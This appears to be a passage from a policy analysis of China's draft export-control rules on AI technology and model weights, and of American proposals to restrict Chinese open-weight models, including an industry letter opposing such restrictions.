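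The licence might not delay open-weight models much. A commerce ministry spokesperson said that developers who publish their technology would get automatic licences almost as soon as they report it (IT之家, *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术*, 2026). The rules wouldn't cover technology that is already public, or customers abroad who use a model through a paid service. Colville, in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*, writes that automatic licences for imported goods usually take ten working days and that no procedure exists yet for technology. At that speed, developers would wait about two weeks. But Colville also thinks the ministries could later use the same procedure to delay or block releases.

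The draft goes further on hacking and would ban the export of AI that is highly capable of writing malicious code and evading defences. It's unclear whether this would cover a general model such as GLM-5.3. The Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal thinks it may matter whether a system is designed specifically or mainly for sensitive targets (*技术出口目录修订（上篇）*, 2026). None of the AI items Colville lists concerns biological weapons, so a model with dangerous knowledge of biology would need a licence only if it met one of the other criteria.

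Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) gives 15 November as the deadline for comments on the draft, which was still a proposal on 20 November. One part has applied since 16 October and requires companies to register with the commerce ministry before licensing the listed technologies, including model weights, abroad. ChinaTalk notes that the proposal gives developers a reason to publish sooner, because anything they publish before the final rule takes effect will count as public. The proposal could therefore bring some releases forward before it delays any.

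### American proposals against Chinese models

In July 2026 the White House preferred banning particular Chinese models to banning all of them, according to a *New York Times* report summarised in The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the government could sanction Chinese companies if they had stolen American technology. By September Washington had decided against a general ban.

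A ban on using a model meets Commey's condition for a policy that mainly delays defenders, because defenders would obey it and attackers wouldn't. Sanctions on the developer could do more to slow its next model, by reducing its income or cutting it off from suppliers.

On 24 July, technology companies and industry groups published a letter opposing what they called "premature restrictions" on open-weight models (Chow, 2026, *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about 'premature restrictions' of open-weight models*). It had 32 signatories by Xinhua's count (*Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models*, 2026). The signatories accepted that open weights carry real risks. Their main security arguments were that defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use, and that a few closed models could become single points of failure. They also asked lawmakers to distinguish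 ordinary distillation from theft.

Many of the signatories make money from open models, including Nvidia, which sells the chips to run them. The companies on the other side have interests too. According to The Decoder, the *Times* reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were privately lobbying for restrictions on Chinese open models, which compete with theirs at lower prices. However, OpenAI later signed the letter.
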